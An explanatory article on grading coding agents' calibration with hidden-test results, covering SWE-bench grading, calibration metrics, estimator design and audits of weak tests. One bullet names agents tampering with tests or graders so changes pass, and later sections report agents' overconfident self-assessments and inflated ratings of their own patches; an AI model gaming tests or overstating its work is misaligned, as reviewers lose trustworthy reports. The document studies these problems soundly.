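# Automated test outcomes as ground truth for grading coding agents' calibration

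## Background: confidence, calibration and the test result as a label

A coding agent is a large language model with tools for working on software. Given a task in ordinary language, such as a bug report, the agent reads and edits files in the repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history), runs commands, looks at the output, and eventually submits a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. Whoever receives the patch can ask the agent for the probability that it is right, which is called the agent's confidence. If that confidence were reliable, a team could merge the patches marked 95% after a quick look and spend its review time on the ones marked 50%.

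To check whether the probabilities are reliable enough for that use, someone has to collect many patches, note the confidence attached to each, and compare these values with a record of which patches were right. Usually a script creates this record by running tests on each patch and using the result, pass or fail, as the patch's label.

### How a benchmark task turns a patch into a label

The usual pattern comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks taken from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as a pull request, a developer's proposed change to the code. The project had accepted the change, which resolved a reported issue and edited the project's test files. Jimenez and colleagues split each pull request into a test patch, containing the edits to test files, and a reference fix (or gold patch), containing everything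 else. They then ran the tests with and without the reference fix and kept the task only if the fix made at least one failing test pass.

Those two runs also divide the tests into two groups. Evaluation tests (FAIL_TO_PASS in the benchmark's files) fail before the fix and must pass after it, so they check that the patch resolves the issue. Regression tests (PASS_TO_PASS) passed before the fix and must still pass, so they check that the patch broke nothing else. The agent gets the issue text and the pre-fix code. It does not see the tests (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024), so they are called hidden tests.

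The grading script in the 2023 paper then works like this:

1. It resets the repository to its state just before the original fix and installs the project in a prepared environment. (Newer versions use a Docker container, a sealed environment with fixed package versions.)
2. It adds the hidden tests.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch will not apply, even after an automatic repair, the score is 0.
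4. It runs the tests and extracts a status for each one from the printed log.
5. It compares those statuses with the two lists. The patch resolves the task only if every evaluation test and every regression test passes, and a test missing from the log counts as failed.

That label gives no partial credit, so a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests fails. In the grading code that SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents, a skipped regression test does not count against the patch, but a skipped evaluation test counts as a failure. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* lists separate counts for failures that probably came from the environment, such as a browser that never started, and for failures that could have come from either the environment or the patch. Both kinds remain in the totals. The label therefore depends on the tests, environment, scripts and decision rule, which together are called the "grader".

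A single label can rest on little evidence. About 60% of the original SWE-bench tasks have exactly one evaluation test. The median task has 51 regression tests, but these come from the test files that the original pull request edited, so they can miss damage in distant parts of the repository.

The scheme has remained in use longer than the benchmark. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors for Java and other languages, for issues with images and for longer tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 tasks, was for a time the standard score reported in model releases. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), blamed contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks in training. It recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a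 harder benchmark built with the same two lists of tests.

### Measuring calibration on ten runs

An agent is calibrated if, among the changes to which it gives probability *p* of success, a fraction *p* succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write this as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The ten runs below use invented numbers, and we assume for now that their outcomes are correct.

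| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The reliability curve plots each group's success rate against its confidence. The agent succeeded on 75% of the runs it marked 0.9, on 50% of those it marked 0.7 and on 50% of those it marked 0.4. A calibrated agent's points would lie on the diagonal. The first two points lie below it (too confident) and the third lies above it (not confident enough). Mean confidence is 0.72 and the overall success rate is 0.60, which gives an overconfidence of 0.12.

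Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, ignoring their direction and weighting each group, or bin, by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{success rate}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b \rvert$$

For the ten runs, ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16. This value depends on the choice of bins. With all ten runs in one bin, ECE drops to 0.12, because the underconfident pair at 0.4 offsets part of the overconfidence elsewhere. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) warn about this cancellation in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. They also point out that many narrow bins leave few runs in each, which makes the estimates noisy. The bin at 0.4 holds two runs, so changing one outcome would move its success rate from 50% to 0% or 100%.

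The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - Y_i)^2$$

A success at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a failure at 0.9 adds 0.81. The ten terms add up to 2.52, so their mean, the score, is 0.252. The score is a proper scoring rule, so an agent gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. It also splits into three parts, a decomposition that Lin and colleagues credit to Murphy. The reliability part (0.027) is the weighted squared gap between confidence and success rate. The resolution part (0.015) measures how far the groups' success rates spread around the overall 60%, and it is subtracted, which improves the agent's score. The last part (0.240) depends only on the overall success rate. Together they give 0.027 − 0.015 + 0.240 = 0.252.

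AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence ranks successes above failures. The 6 successes and 4 failures here form 24 success-failure pairs. The success had the higher confidence in 11 pairs, the failure had the higher confidence in 5, and 8 were ties. With the usual half credit for ties, AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24 = 0.625, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The formula printed in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives ties no credit, and applied literally to these runs it yields 11/24, or 0.46. Ties will be common if an agent gives its confidence in round numbers, so an evaluation should state how it treats them.

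Two other agents have the same ten outcomes as this one (A). Agent B gives 0.6 every time. Agent C gives 0.9 to each run that succeeds and 0.8 to each run that fails.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.12 | 0 | 0.26 |
| ECE | 0.16 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | 0.252 | 0.240 | 0.262 |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Agent B is perfectly calibrated and has the best Brier score of the three, but its confidence is useless for choosing which patches to review because it reports the overall success rate for every patch. Rabanser and colleagues describe the same problem with a hypothetical code reviewer that assigns about 70% confidence to every finding, real or spurious. Agent C has the worst calibration, yet a cut-off at 0.85 would perfectly separate its successes from its failures. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent's confidence distinguishes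 correct patches from incorrect ones, and an evaluation should also report a ranking measure.

### Why tests became the usual label

All of these scores need a Y for every run, and stable estimates need hundreds of runs. Tests supply these labels quickly, without anyone having to read a patch. Jimenez and colleagues chose coding tasks partly because running unit tests is an easy way to verify a solution. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* reports that grading SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, takes about 30 minutes on a 16-core machine. Another laboratory can also run the same tests on the same patch and get the same label, provided the environment hasn't changed.

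Researchers treat test results as the standard to measure against. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) distinguishes an agent's hidden ability to fix an issue from two observable outcomes, whether it submitted a patch and whether the patch passes the tests. It calls the second "the closest thing to ground truth". *AutoRefine* (2026), which calibrates AI judges of code, uses test outcomes as its trustworthy labels before moving to noisier ones. Trusting test results seems right as a relative judgement, because they are much better evidence of whether an issue is fixed than the mere existence of a patch.

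### What a pass leaves open

Still, a passing change is not the same as a correct one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, its output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. The first three are usually easy to set up, but the oracle is hard because nobody has a list of right answers for most real programs. This is known as the oracle problem.

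The running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Suppose an agent writes a version that checks only for divisibility by 4. It gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and 2000, so it would pass a test suite with just those three years. The suite would expose the fault only if somebody thought to include a year such as 1900.

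Tests can also reject sensible repairs. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench task from the scikit-learn library, based on an issue about a parameter that the code ignores. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with one exact wording, which the developers settled on in a discussion that the agent cannot see. A sensible repair with a differently worded warning would fail.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formally defines ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and adds that nobody can know it in all but trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general it cannot be both. Benchmark tests are a real oracle in this sense, written by developers who had one particular fix in front of them. Regression tests have a further weakness because,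 as Mughal and Bilal note, tests that record what the code currently does inherit any fault in that behavior.

### Truth against label

Crossing the truth about a change with its label gives four cases. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, of which 80 are correct:

| | Label: pass | Label: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct change | 76 | 4 (false fails) | 80 |
| Wrong change | 5 (false passes) | 15 | 20 |

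The false-pass rate, α, is the share of wrong changes that get a passing label, here 5/20, or 25%. The false-fail rate, β, is the share of correct changes that get a failing label, here 4/80, or 5%. These names are clearer than "false negative", which has no fixed meaning in this literature. Deng and colleagues use it for a valid solution that the tests reject, while *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) uses it for a failure reported as a pass.

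People easily confuse the false-pass rate with the share of passes that are wrong. In the table the latter is 5 out of 81 passes, about 6%, while α is 25%. The two have different denominators, and they can move far apart. Give the same tests to a weaker agent with 20 correct changes and 80 wrong ones, and keep α and β as they were. Now 19 correct changes and 20 wrong ones pass, so 51% of the passes are wrong. Writing π for the true share of correct changes, the general formula is

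$$\text{share of passes that are wrong} = \frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi) + (1-\beta)\pi}$$

(In practice α may change with the agent too, since a stronger agent's mistakes could be subtler and harder for tests to catch.)

A reviewer can estimate the share of passes that are wrong by checking a sample of passing patches by hand. To estimate α, the reviewer also needs to know how many wrong patches the tests rejected, and so has to check some failing patches too, because a few of those will be correct. The test labels also distort the success rate. The weaker agent passes 39% of the time though only 20% of its changes are correct, so it would look underconfident if it correctly reported 20% confidence in every change.

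Wrong labels have these main sources:

- **Weak tests** miss faults and produce false passes.
- **Overspecified tests** demand details that the task never states and produce false fails.
- **Flaky tests** both pass and fail on the same code, so the label depends partly on luck.
- **Drift** is a stable change of verdict on the same code, after a change in the test list, the environment or an outside service.
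- **Exit codes and lint output** can mislead when they stand in for tests. An exit code is the number a command returns when it finishes, and a linter is a tool that looks for suspicious code without running it. Neither directly measures whether the change does its task.
- **Tampering** happens when an agent changes, skips or bypasses the tests or the grader, so that its change passes without doing the task.

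## Asking an agent for its confidence and stating what it is confident about

A calibration record pairs each label with a confidence, which depends heavily on how an evaluator asks for it. Rewording the prompt can move the average confidence by more than ten percentage points, sometimes without making the confidences any better at separating good patches from bad ones.

An evaluator can compute a model's confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens (the word fragments it writes), or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) calls token-based numbers intrinsic confidence and stated numbers reflective confidence. Work on agents mostly uses stated numbers. One reason is that most commercial interfaces to leading models don't expose token probabilities, as *Confidence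 Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### When to ask, whom to ask and what they may see

A confidence estimate made before the work starts can help a team decide whether to give the task to an agent. During the work, a low estimate could justify stopping a failing run early. Afterwards, an estimate could help a reviewer decide how carefully to check the patch. This last estimate is about one particular patch, whereas the first is about an attempt that doesn't exist yet, and two attempts at the same task can end differently.

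The evaluator can ask the agent that did the work for its confidence in the same conversation. Alternatively, a fresh instance of the same model, or a different model, can read the task and the patch and give its own estimate. Asking the working agent takes little extra compute, but unlike using a separate reader, it adds each question to the run and could change what the agent does next.

What the estimator may read and run matters most for questions asked early. If it can edit files and run tests, it can attempt the task before answering, and its answer then assesses finished work instead of forecasting a result. This can happen on short problems even without tools, because a reasoning model can work out the whole solution in its hidden reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) therefore set the hidden reasoning budget to zero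 when they asked for forecasts on short problems.

### Three models on the same 100 tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, varied the timing and wording of the question but kept the tasks fixed. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where solutions average 107 lines across 4.1 files. Three models then at the frontier (GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) attempted the tasks. For each attempt, an estimator built on the same model gave a probability from 0 to 100. Estimators could read files, search the code and inspect its history, but could not edit or execute anything, so they could not see test results.

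The estimators worked under four sets of instructions:

- **Before the work**, the estimator saw the task and the untouched repository. The prompt told it to explore the repository and then estimate P(success).
- **During the work**, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run's steps, it read the partial run. The prompt suggested considering whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found the root cause, and whether there were signs of confusion.
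- **After the work**, it saw the patch and the changed repository, and estimated P(correct).
- **Under the bug-finding prompt**, which the paper calls adversarial, it saw the same material as after the work but had to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps, and report them, before estimating.

The hidden tests supplied the labels. The table gives 95% intervals for AUROC in brackets where the paper reports them. The last row is calculated from the success rates.

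| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean confidence, after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC, bug-finding | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |
| ECE, after | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, bug-finding | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
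| Brier score, bug-finding | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score of always giving the success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

After the work, mean confidence exceeded the success rate by 34 to 55 percentage points. Before the work, Gemini's mean confidence was 99%, so its estimates could barely distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. The errors were mostly overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failing patches were 70% or higher, while 11% of estimates for passing patches were below 30%.

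The ranking results are much less certain. Nearly all the intervals include 0.5, because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked outcomes slightly better than estimates made after it, even though the later estimator had seen the patch. Kaddour and colleagues call the pattern suggestive and propose that a plausible-looking patch reassures the estimator. On one task, adding a dark-mode policy to the qutebrowser browser, the early estimate was 45%, on the grounds that the right internal key would be hard to know without outside documentation. The later estimate, made after seeing tidy code, was 82%, but the patch failed. The explanation might be right, but none of the individual differences is statistically significant. The three models also attempted the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate replications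 would be.

The bug-finding prompt reduced overconfidence for every model. In one case from the OpenLibrary project, the ordinary reviewer gave 85% confidence to a one-line addition that looked sensible. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still drop the new field and gave 25%, and the patch failed. The bug-finding prompt raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

Even so, the improved numbers were poor as probabilities. The last two rows of the table compare the bug-finding estimates with a constant forecast equal to each model's success rate, and the constant wins every time. Spiess and colleagues express this comparison as a skill score:

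$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{r(1-r)}$$

Here *r* is the success rate, and a constant forecast of *r* has a skill of zero. The bug-finding estimates come out at about −0.4 for GPT, −2.0 for Gemini and −0.3 for Claude. (A constant forecast requires knowing the success rate in advance, of course, which the estimators did not.)

### Confidence that moves during a run

Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' confidence fell as they worked, a pattern they call "cold feet". Between 25% and 75% of the way through a run, average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. This drop would be useful if it happened mainly in failing runs, but average confidence in successes and failures stayed within about five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell further on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed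 (38 points). Gemini's confidence became somewhat better at distinguishing successes from failures, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

GPT's ECE still improved, because its average confidence had fallen closer to its low success rate. At the 75% mark its ECE was 0.19, compared with 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt, but its AUROC was only 0.53. On easier tasks, the same drop in confidence could have made its ECE worse.

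Barkan and colleagues saw a different pattern when they ran ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks, allowing up to 70 tool calls per task and asking the working agent for a new confidence estimate after every call. They told the agent that accurate estimates mattered more than success. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models gave estimates that separated successes from failures significantly better after submission than after the first tool call, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

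The two studies used different models and tasks, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The point of view could also explain it, since in Barkan's set-up the agent judged its own progress right after taking a step, while in Kaddour's a separate estimator read the transcript with a prompt that mentioned confusion. There seems to be no general rule that confidence rises or falls during a run, and an evaluation that pools estimates from different steps would mix the two effects.

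Barkan and colleagues also ran two experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python problems. In one, models forecast their success before attempting the problems. Every model overestimated its success rate, even when warned that failure would have serious consequences, but most still did better than chance at ranking problems by how likely they were to solve them. In the other experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them. Every model kept predicting more than 50% success despite seeing its earlier failures, though some, particularly the Claude Sonnet models, learned to decline more offers. The models' decisions closely followed their stated probabilities. This is some evidence that stated confidence reflects whatever guides a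 model's choices, even when that confidence is far too high.

The tools an agent uses may also matter. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They measured its mean confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings: without tools, with tools it was only prompted to use, and with tools it had been trained to use through reinforcement learning (training by reward).

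| Mean confidence on wrong answers | No tools | Tools by prompting | Tools after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Web search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code interpreter, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code interpreter, AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code interpreter, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code execution made it less so. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search nearly always returns something, which the model takes as support, whereas running code can produce an error. This explanation seems plausible for coding agents, which both search and run code. But the questions covered general knowledge and mathematics, and the model was very small by current standards. Also, 87% confidence in a wrong answer is still severe overconfidence, and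 a program that runs without errors can be wrong. Logs should record which commands the estimator ran and whether it had web access, because two otherwise identical questions may not be comparable without that information.

### The working agent or a fresh reader

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges its own patch differently inside the conversation that produced it. They had models write patches for SWE-bench issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, then rate the correctness of each patch. When the patch appeared in a fresh conversation, the ratings separated passing from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same response that produced it, and to 0.92 when it did so in a follow-up message. Rating in the original conversation raised scores mainly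 for incorrect patches. In a related test on insecure patches, telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference, so the effect came from the patch's place in the conversation.

The 0.99 is far above anything in Kaddour's results, and probably reflects the selected issues more than what a fresh reader can usually achieve. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit on SWE-bench Verified. They compared the confidence a model stated at the end of its own output with the verdict of an independent call to the same model. The independent call raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by less than 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5, and made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. ECE improved for the two Gemini models and got worse for the other two.

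A fresh reader therefore looks like the better default, though the gain may be small. It can still be overconfident, as Kaddour's estimators were, even though all of them were separate from the working agent. Switching to another company's model doesn't guarantee improvement either. In a side test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and all the combinations were overconfident.

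A team should evaluate the same arrangement it plans to use in practice. When Khullar and colleagues had a model rate patches written by a different model, AUROC was 0.99 in every format, so the drop disappeared. An evaluation on a ready-made collection of other models' patches would not have revealed the drop.

### Which event the number refers to

"How likely is it that this works?" can refer to at least three events:

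1. **The hidden tests will pass.** Every test on the grader's list gives the required result. This depends on the patch and on the list, including any mistakes in the list.
2. **The patch is correct.** It does what the task asks and breaks nothing else, whatever the tests report.
3. **A maintainer would merge it.** The project's developers would accept the change, which also depends on style, scope, documentation and whether they want the feature at all.

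The probability that a patch is correct can differ greatly from the probability that it passes the hidden tests. In the scikit-learn task whose hidden test requires one exact warning text, an agent with a sensible repair could reasonably give 95% to being correct and 5% to passing. If an evaluator asks about correctness but grades by tests, the agent's accurate answer is scored as a large error.

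The effect on the average is easy to work out. Suppose an agent's probabilities of correctness are perfectly calibrated, so that its mean confidence equals π, the true share of correct patches. With false-pass rate α and false-fail rate β, the tests pass a share π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α. The measured overconfidence is the difference:

$$\pi - \left[\pi(1-\beta) + (1-\pi)\alpha\right] = \pi\beta - (1-\pi)\alpha$$

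If half the patches are correct, and the tests reject 20% of the correct ones and pass 10% of the wrong ones, a perfectly calibrated agent looks 5 points overconfident. If the two error rates are swapped, it looks 5 points underconfident. The two kinds of error can also cancel in the average, but some individual labels are still wrong, which will usually lower AUROC.

Many existing studies have some version of this mismatch:

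| Study | What the question referred to | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues, before the work | The agent succeeds at the task | Hidden tests |
| Kaddour and colleagues, after the work | The patch is correct | Hidden tests |
| Barkan and colleagues, job offers | A correct solution, which the instructions define as passing all test cases | Test cases |
| Barkan and colleagues, SWE-bench | The edits have resolved the issue | Hidden tests |
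| Khullar and colleagues | Correctness on a ten-point scale | Hidden tests |

Only the job-offer instructions state the event that the label measures. Barkan's final SWE-bench question comes close because it tells the agent that somebody will now test the repository, but it still asks whether the issue is resolved. On Khullar's scale, a 7 or 8 means a largely correct patch that passes most tests, but such a patch gets a failing label if the label requires passing all of them.

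In Kaddour's results, the mismatch would make a reviewer look overconfident for correctly approving a patch that the tests wrongly rejected. Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro would therefore widen the measured gap, though they are unlikely to explain all 34 to 55 points of it.

Spiess and colleagues showed in 2024 that calibration depends on the definition of success. They had older models complete single lines of code, then checked whether each completion exactly matched the original line and whether it passed all the project's tests. GPT-3.5's completions passed the tests 33% of the time and matched the original 24% of the time, so the same confidence values would look 9 points more overconfident under exact matching. Passing tests was the more sensible criterion, since different code can do the same job, but almost 7% of the exact matches failed the tests. Spiess and colleagues traced these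 failures to flaky tests that depended on things like network conditions and execution order. Across their tasks, raw confidence was well calibrated only for exact matches in code completion. Where average token probability exceeded 90%, only 52% of line completions passed the tests. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the choice of correctness measure can change which confidence method performs best.

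A question about whether "the tests will pass" should specify that *every* listed test must pass, because a patch can pass most of the tests without resolving the task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a pilot in which the agent Claude Code attempted five tasks from one repository. Its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully resolved only one task. Two of the failed patches left all existing behavior intact but missed the required change, and the other two broke five and seven tests that had previously passed. Five tasks are too few to tell us much about the agent's ability, but they show how much the average share of tests passed can differ from the share of tasks fully resolved.

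Correctness and test results can be kept separate from the start. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a procedure for building new benchmark tasks in which one agent attempts the task without seeing the tests. A reviewer then decides whether the submission meets the task's requirements. The reviewer is told that neither passing nor failing the tests settles this question. If the test results conflict with the reviewer's judgement, the reviewer repairs the tests and leaves the submission and the judgement unchanged. The reviewer is a model and can be wrong, but the record keeps its judgement separate from the test results.

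### Rescaling confidence with Platt scaling

If an agent is consistently too confident, an evaluator can correct its numbers afterwards. The usual method is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression (a standard formula for turning a score into a probability) to past pairs of confidence and outcome:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a x + b)}}$$

Here *x* is the original confidence, often converted to log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), and *c′* is the corrected confidence. The fit chooses *a* and *b* to match the outcomes as well as possible. The value of *b* shifts all the estimates up or down, and *a* stretches or compresses the differences between them. Two invented fits on the log-odds scale illustrate this, both of which map 73% to 35%:

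| Original confidence | a = 1, b = −1.61 | a = 0.2, b = −0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 31% |
| 73% | 35% | 35% |
| 90% | 64% | 41% |

The fitted *a* is small when the original numbers are only weakly related to the outcome. In the extreme case, every corrected estimate equals the overall success rate, as with Agent B in the ten-run example. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse" and recommend checking the skill score, since a value close to zero indicates the problem.

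Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary post-work estimates and got an ECE of 0.01, against 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. They concluded that for GPT the prompt had only shifted all estimates down, by 11 points on passing patches and 12 on failing ones. The prompt lowered estimates more on failing patches than on passing ones for Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8). This would make the estimates more informative, but neither difference is statistically significant. The ECE of 0.01 is also of limited value, because Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order as long as *a* is positive. AUROC therefore remains at 0.58, and the corrected estimates are probably close to 35% for most patches.

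Rescaling confidence scores does not help a team that reviews the 20% of patches with the lowest confidence, because the same patches end up in that group. It helps when the team needs the probability, for example to weigh the time a review takes against the harm a bug could do. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), a study of models that classify code as defective or vulnerable, found that better calibration scores did not consistently lead to better decisions about which predictions to accept.

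Platt scaling also needs labelled runs from similar work. Spiess and colleagues found that it could take more than 64 examples for rescaling to help, and that results kept improving into the hundreds. They fitted the formula on four-fifths of the data and applied it to the remaining fifth, in rotation, so that no run influenced its own correction. A correction carried over fairly well between two sets of short programming problems, but applying one fitted on line completion to those problems raised ECE from 0.08 to 0.54. On program repair, the task closest to what coding agents do, rescaling did not improve skill. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, argue that one formula is too coarse for repairs. They fit separate formulas to clusters of similar examples and use the probability of the least certain token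 as the confidence score. This lowered calibration error across 14 models, but the score requires access to token probabilities.

The labels for rescaling must come from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a related method, which corrects a model's confidence using its record on similar past tasks. The method kept most of its benefit when the labels came from an independent AI judge that agreed with the true outcomes 91% of the time. It did worse with the model's own verdicts as labels than with no outcomes, because the model mislabelled exactly those runs in which it was confidently wrong. If the labels are test results, rescaling also turns the confidence into an estimate of the chance of passing those tests, even if the original question was about correctness.

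### A question and a record for each run

For a study that grades by hidden tests, a suitable question after the work would be:

> A grader will apply this patch to a clean copy of the repository and run a fixed list of tests that you cannot see. Some check the requested change, and others check that existing behavior still works. (1) What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that every test on the list passes? (2) What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that the patch does what the task requires and breaks nothing else, regardless of the test results?

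The test result grades the agent's confidence that its patch will pass the hidden tests. Grading its confidence that the patch is correct requires a judgement that doesn't just repeat the test result, such as careful human review of a sample. A difference between the two answers is informative, since it may mean the agent suspects that the hidden tests check for something the task never mentions. Asking whether the patch will be merged makes sense only if maintainers will decide whether to merge it. When the agent is asked before it starts work, the same wording can refer to "the patch you submit after one attempt" and include the limit on tool calls or time.

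The evaluator should then keep the following for each run:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Task | Identifier, benchmark version and starting commit (the exact saved state of the code) |
| Working agent | Model version, settings, tools, and limits on steps or time |
| Estimator | Model version, and whether it answered in the working conversation or a fresh one |
| Timing | Before the work, after which step, or after submission |
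| Access | What the estimator could read, which commands it ran and their output, and any web access |
| Question and answer | The exact prompt, the full reply and the number taken from it |
| Patch | The exact version that the estimator judged and the grader tested |
| Test results | The status of every listed test, the environment, the raw log and the final label |
| Correctness review | Who judged the patch, whether they knew the test result, and their verdict |

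The estimator must state its confidence before it can learn the result, and the record should include timestamps that prove this. Keeping the status of every test along with the final label makes it possible to recompute the label if a test turns out to be faulty.

The evaluator also needs to decide in advance how to handle incomplete runs. Some replies will contain no usable number, and some agents will run out of steps without submitting a patch. If the question was whether the agent would succeed, a run with no patch is a failure and belongs in the results. Dropping such runs would raise the success rate and make an overconfident agent look better calibrated than it is. When an agent finished before using all 70 tool calls, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to the remaining steps, so that every step's AUROC covered the same tasks.

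## Finding out how often tests pass wrong changes

On SWE-bench Verified, estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong range from about 1% to 20%. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark whose makers wrote its tests from scratch to avoid weak ones, the estimates from two audits were 43.5% and 0.9%. The auditors put different amounts of effort into finding wrong patches and disagreed about what a patch must do to be correct, so an evaluator can't simply use one audit's figure.

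### Code that never runs and results that nobody checks

A test suite can miss a fault because it never runs the affected code, or because it runs the code but checks too little. For the leap-year function, a suite that tests only 2023 and 2024 never reaches the rule about centuries. Adding 2000 runs that rule but still doesn't expose the faulty version. A coverage tool records which lines a test run executes, so it can automatically find code that the tests never run, but not code that they check too little.

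*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls these weaknesses coverage gaps and semantic blind spots. In its example of a blind spot, the task is to change the web framework Django so that it starts PostgreSQL's command-line client with Python's `subprocess.run` and passes the password in an environment variable, `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables have to be strings, so the reference fix converts the password with `str(passwd)`. The original test tries only the password "secret", which is already a string, so 25 agent patches passed without the conversion. They fail a new test that uses a number as the password.

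Some of the 25 may not deserve to fail. The request doesn't mention numeric passwords, so someone has to decide whether a competent developer should have allowed for them. Much of the disagreement between audits comes from decisions like this.

### Comparing a patch with the reference fix

Audits usually run the same new test on two copies of the project, one with the agent's patch and one with the reference fix. If the results differ, a person or a model decides whether the agent's patch is wrong.

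A language model can write the new tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the repository. The model chose the files, functions and lines where new tests belonged, and the researchers then sampled 61 sets of tests per task. When a passing patch and the reference fix gave different results, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been too weak. In one case where they were, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn was supposed to handle missing data. The original test had missing values in both x and y. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths, so it passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value.

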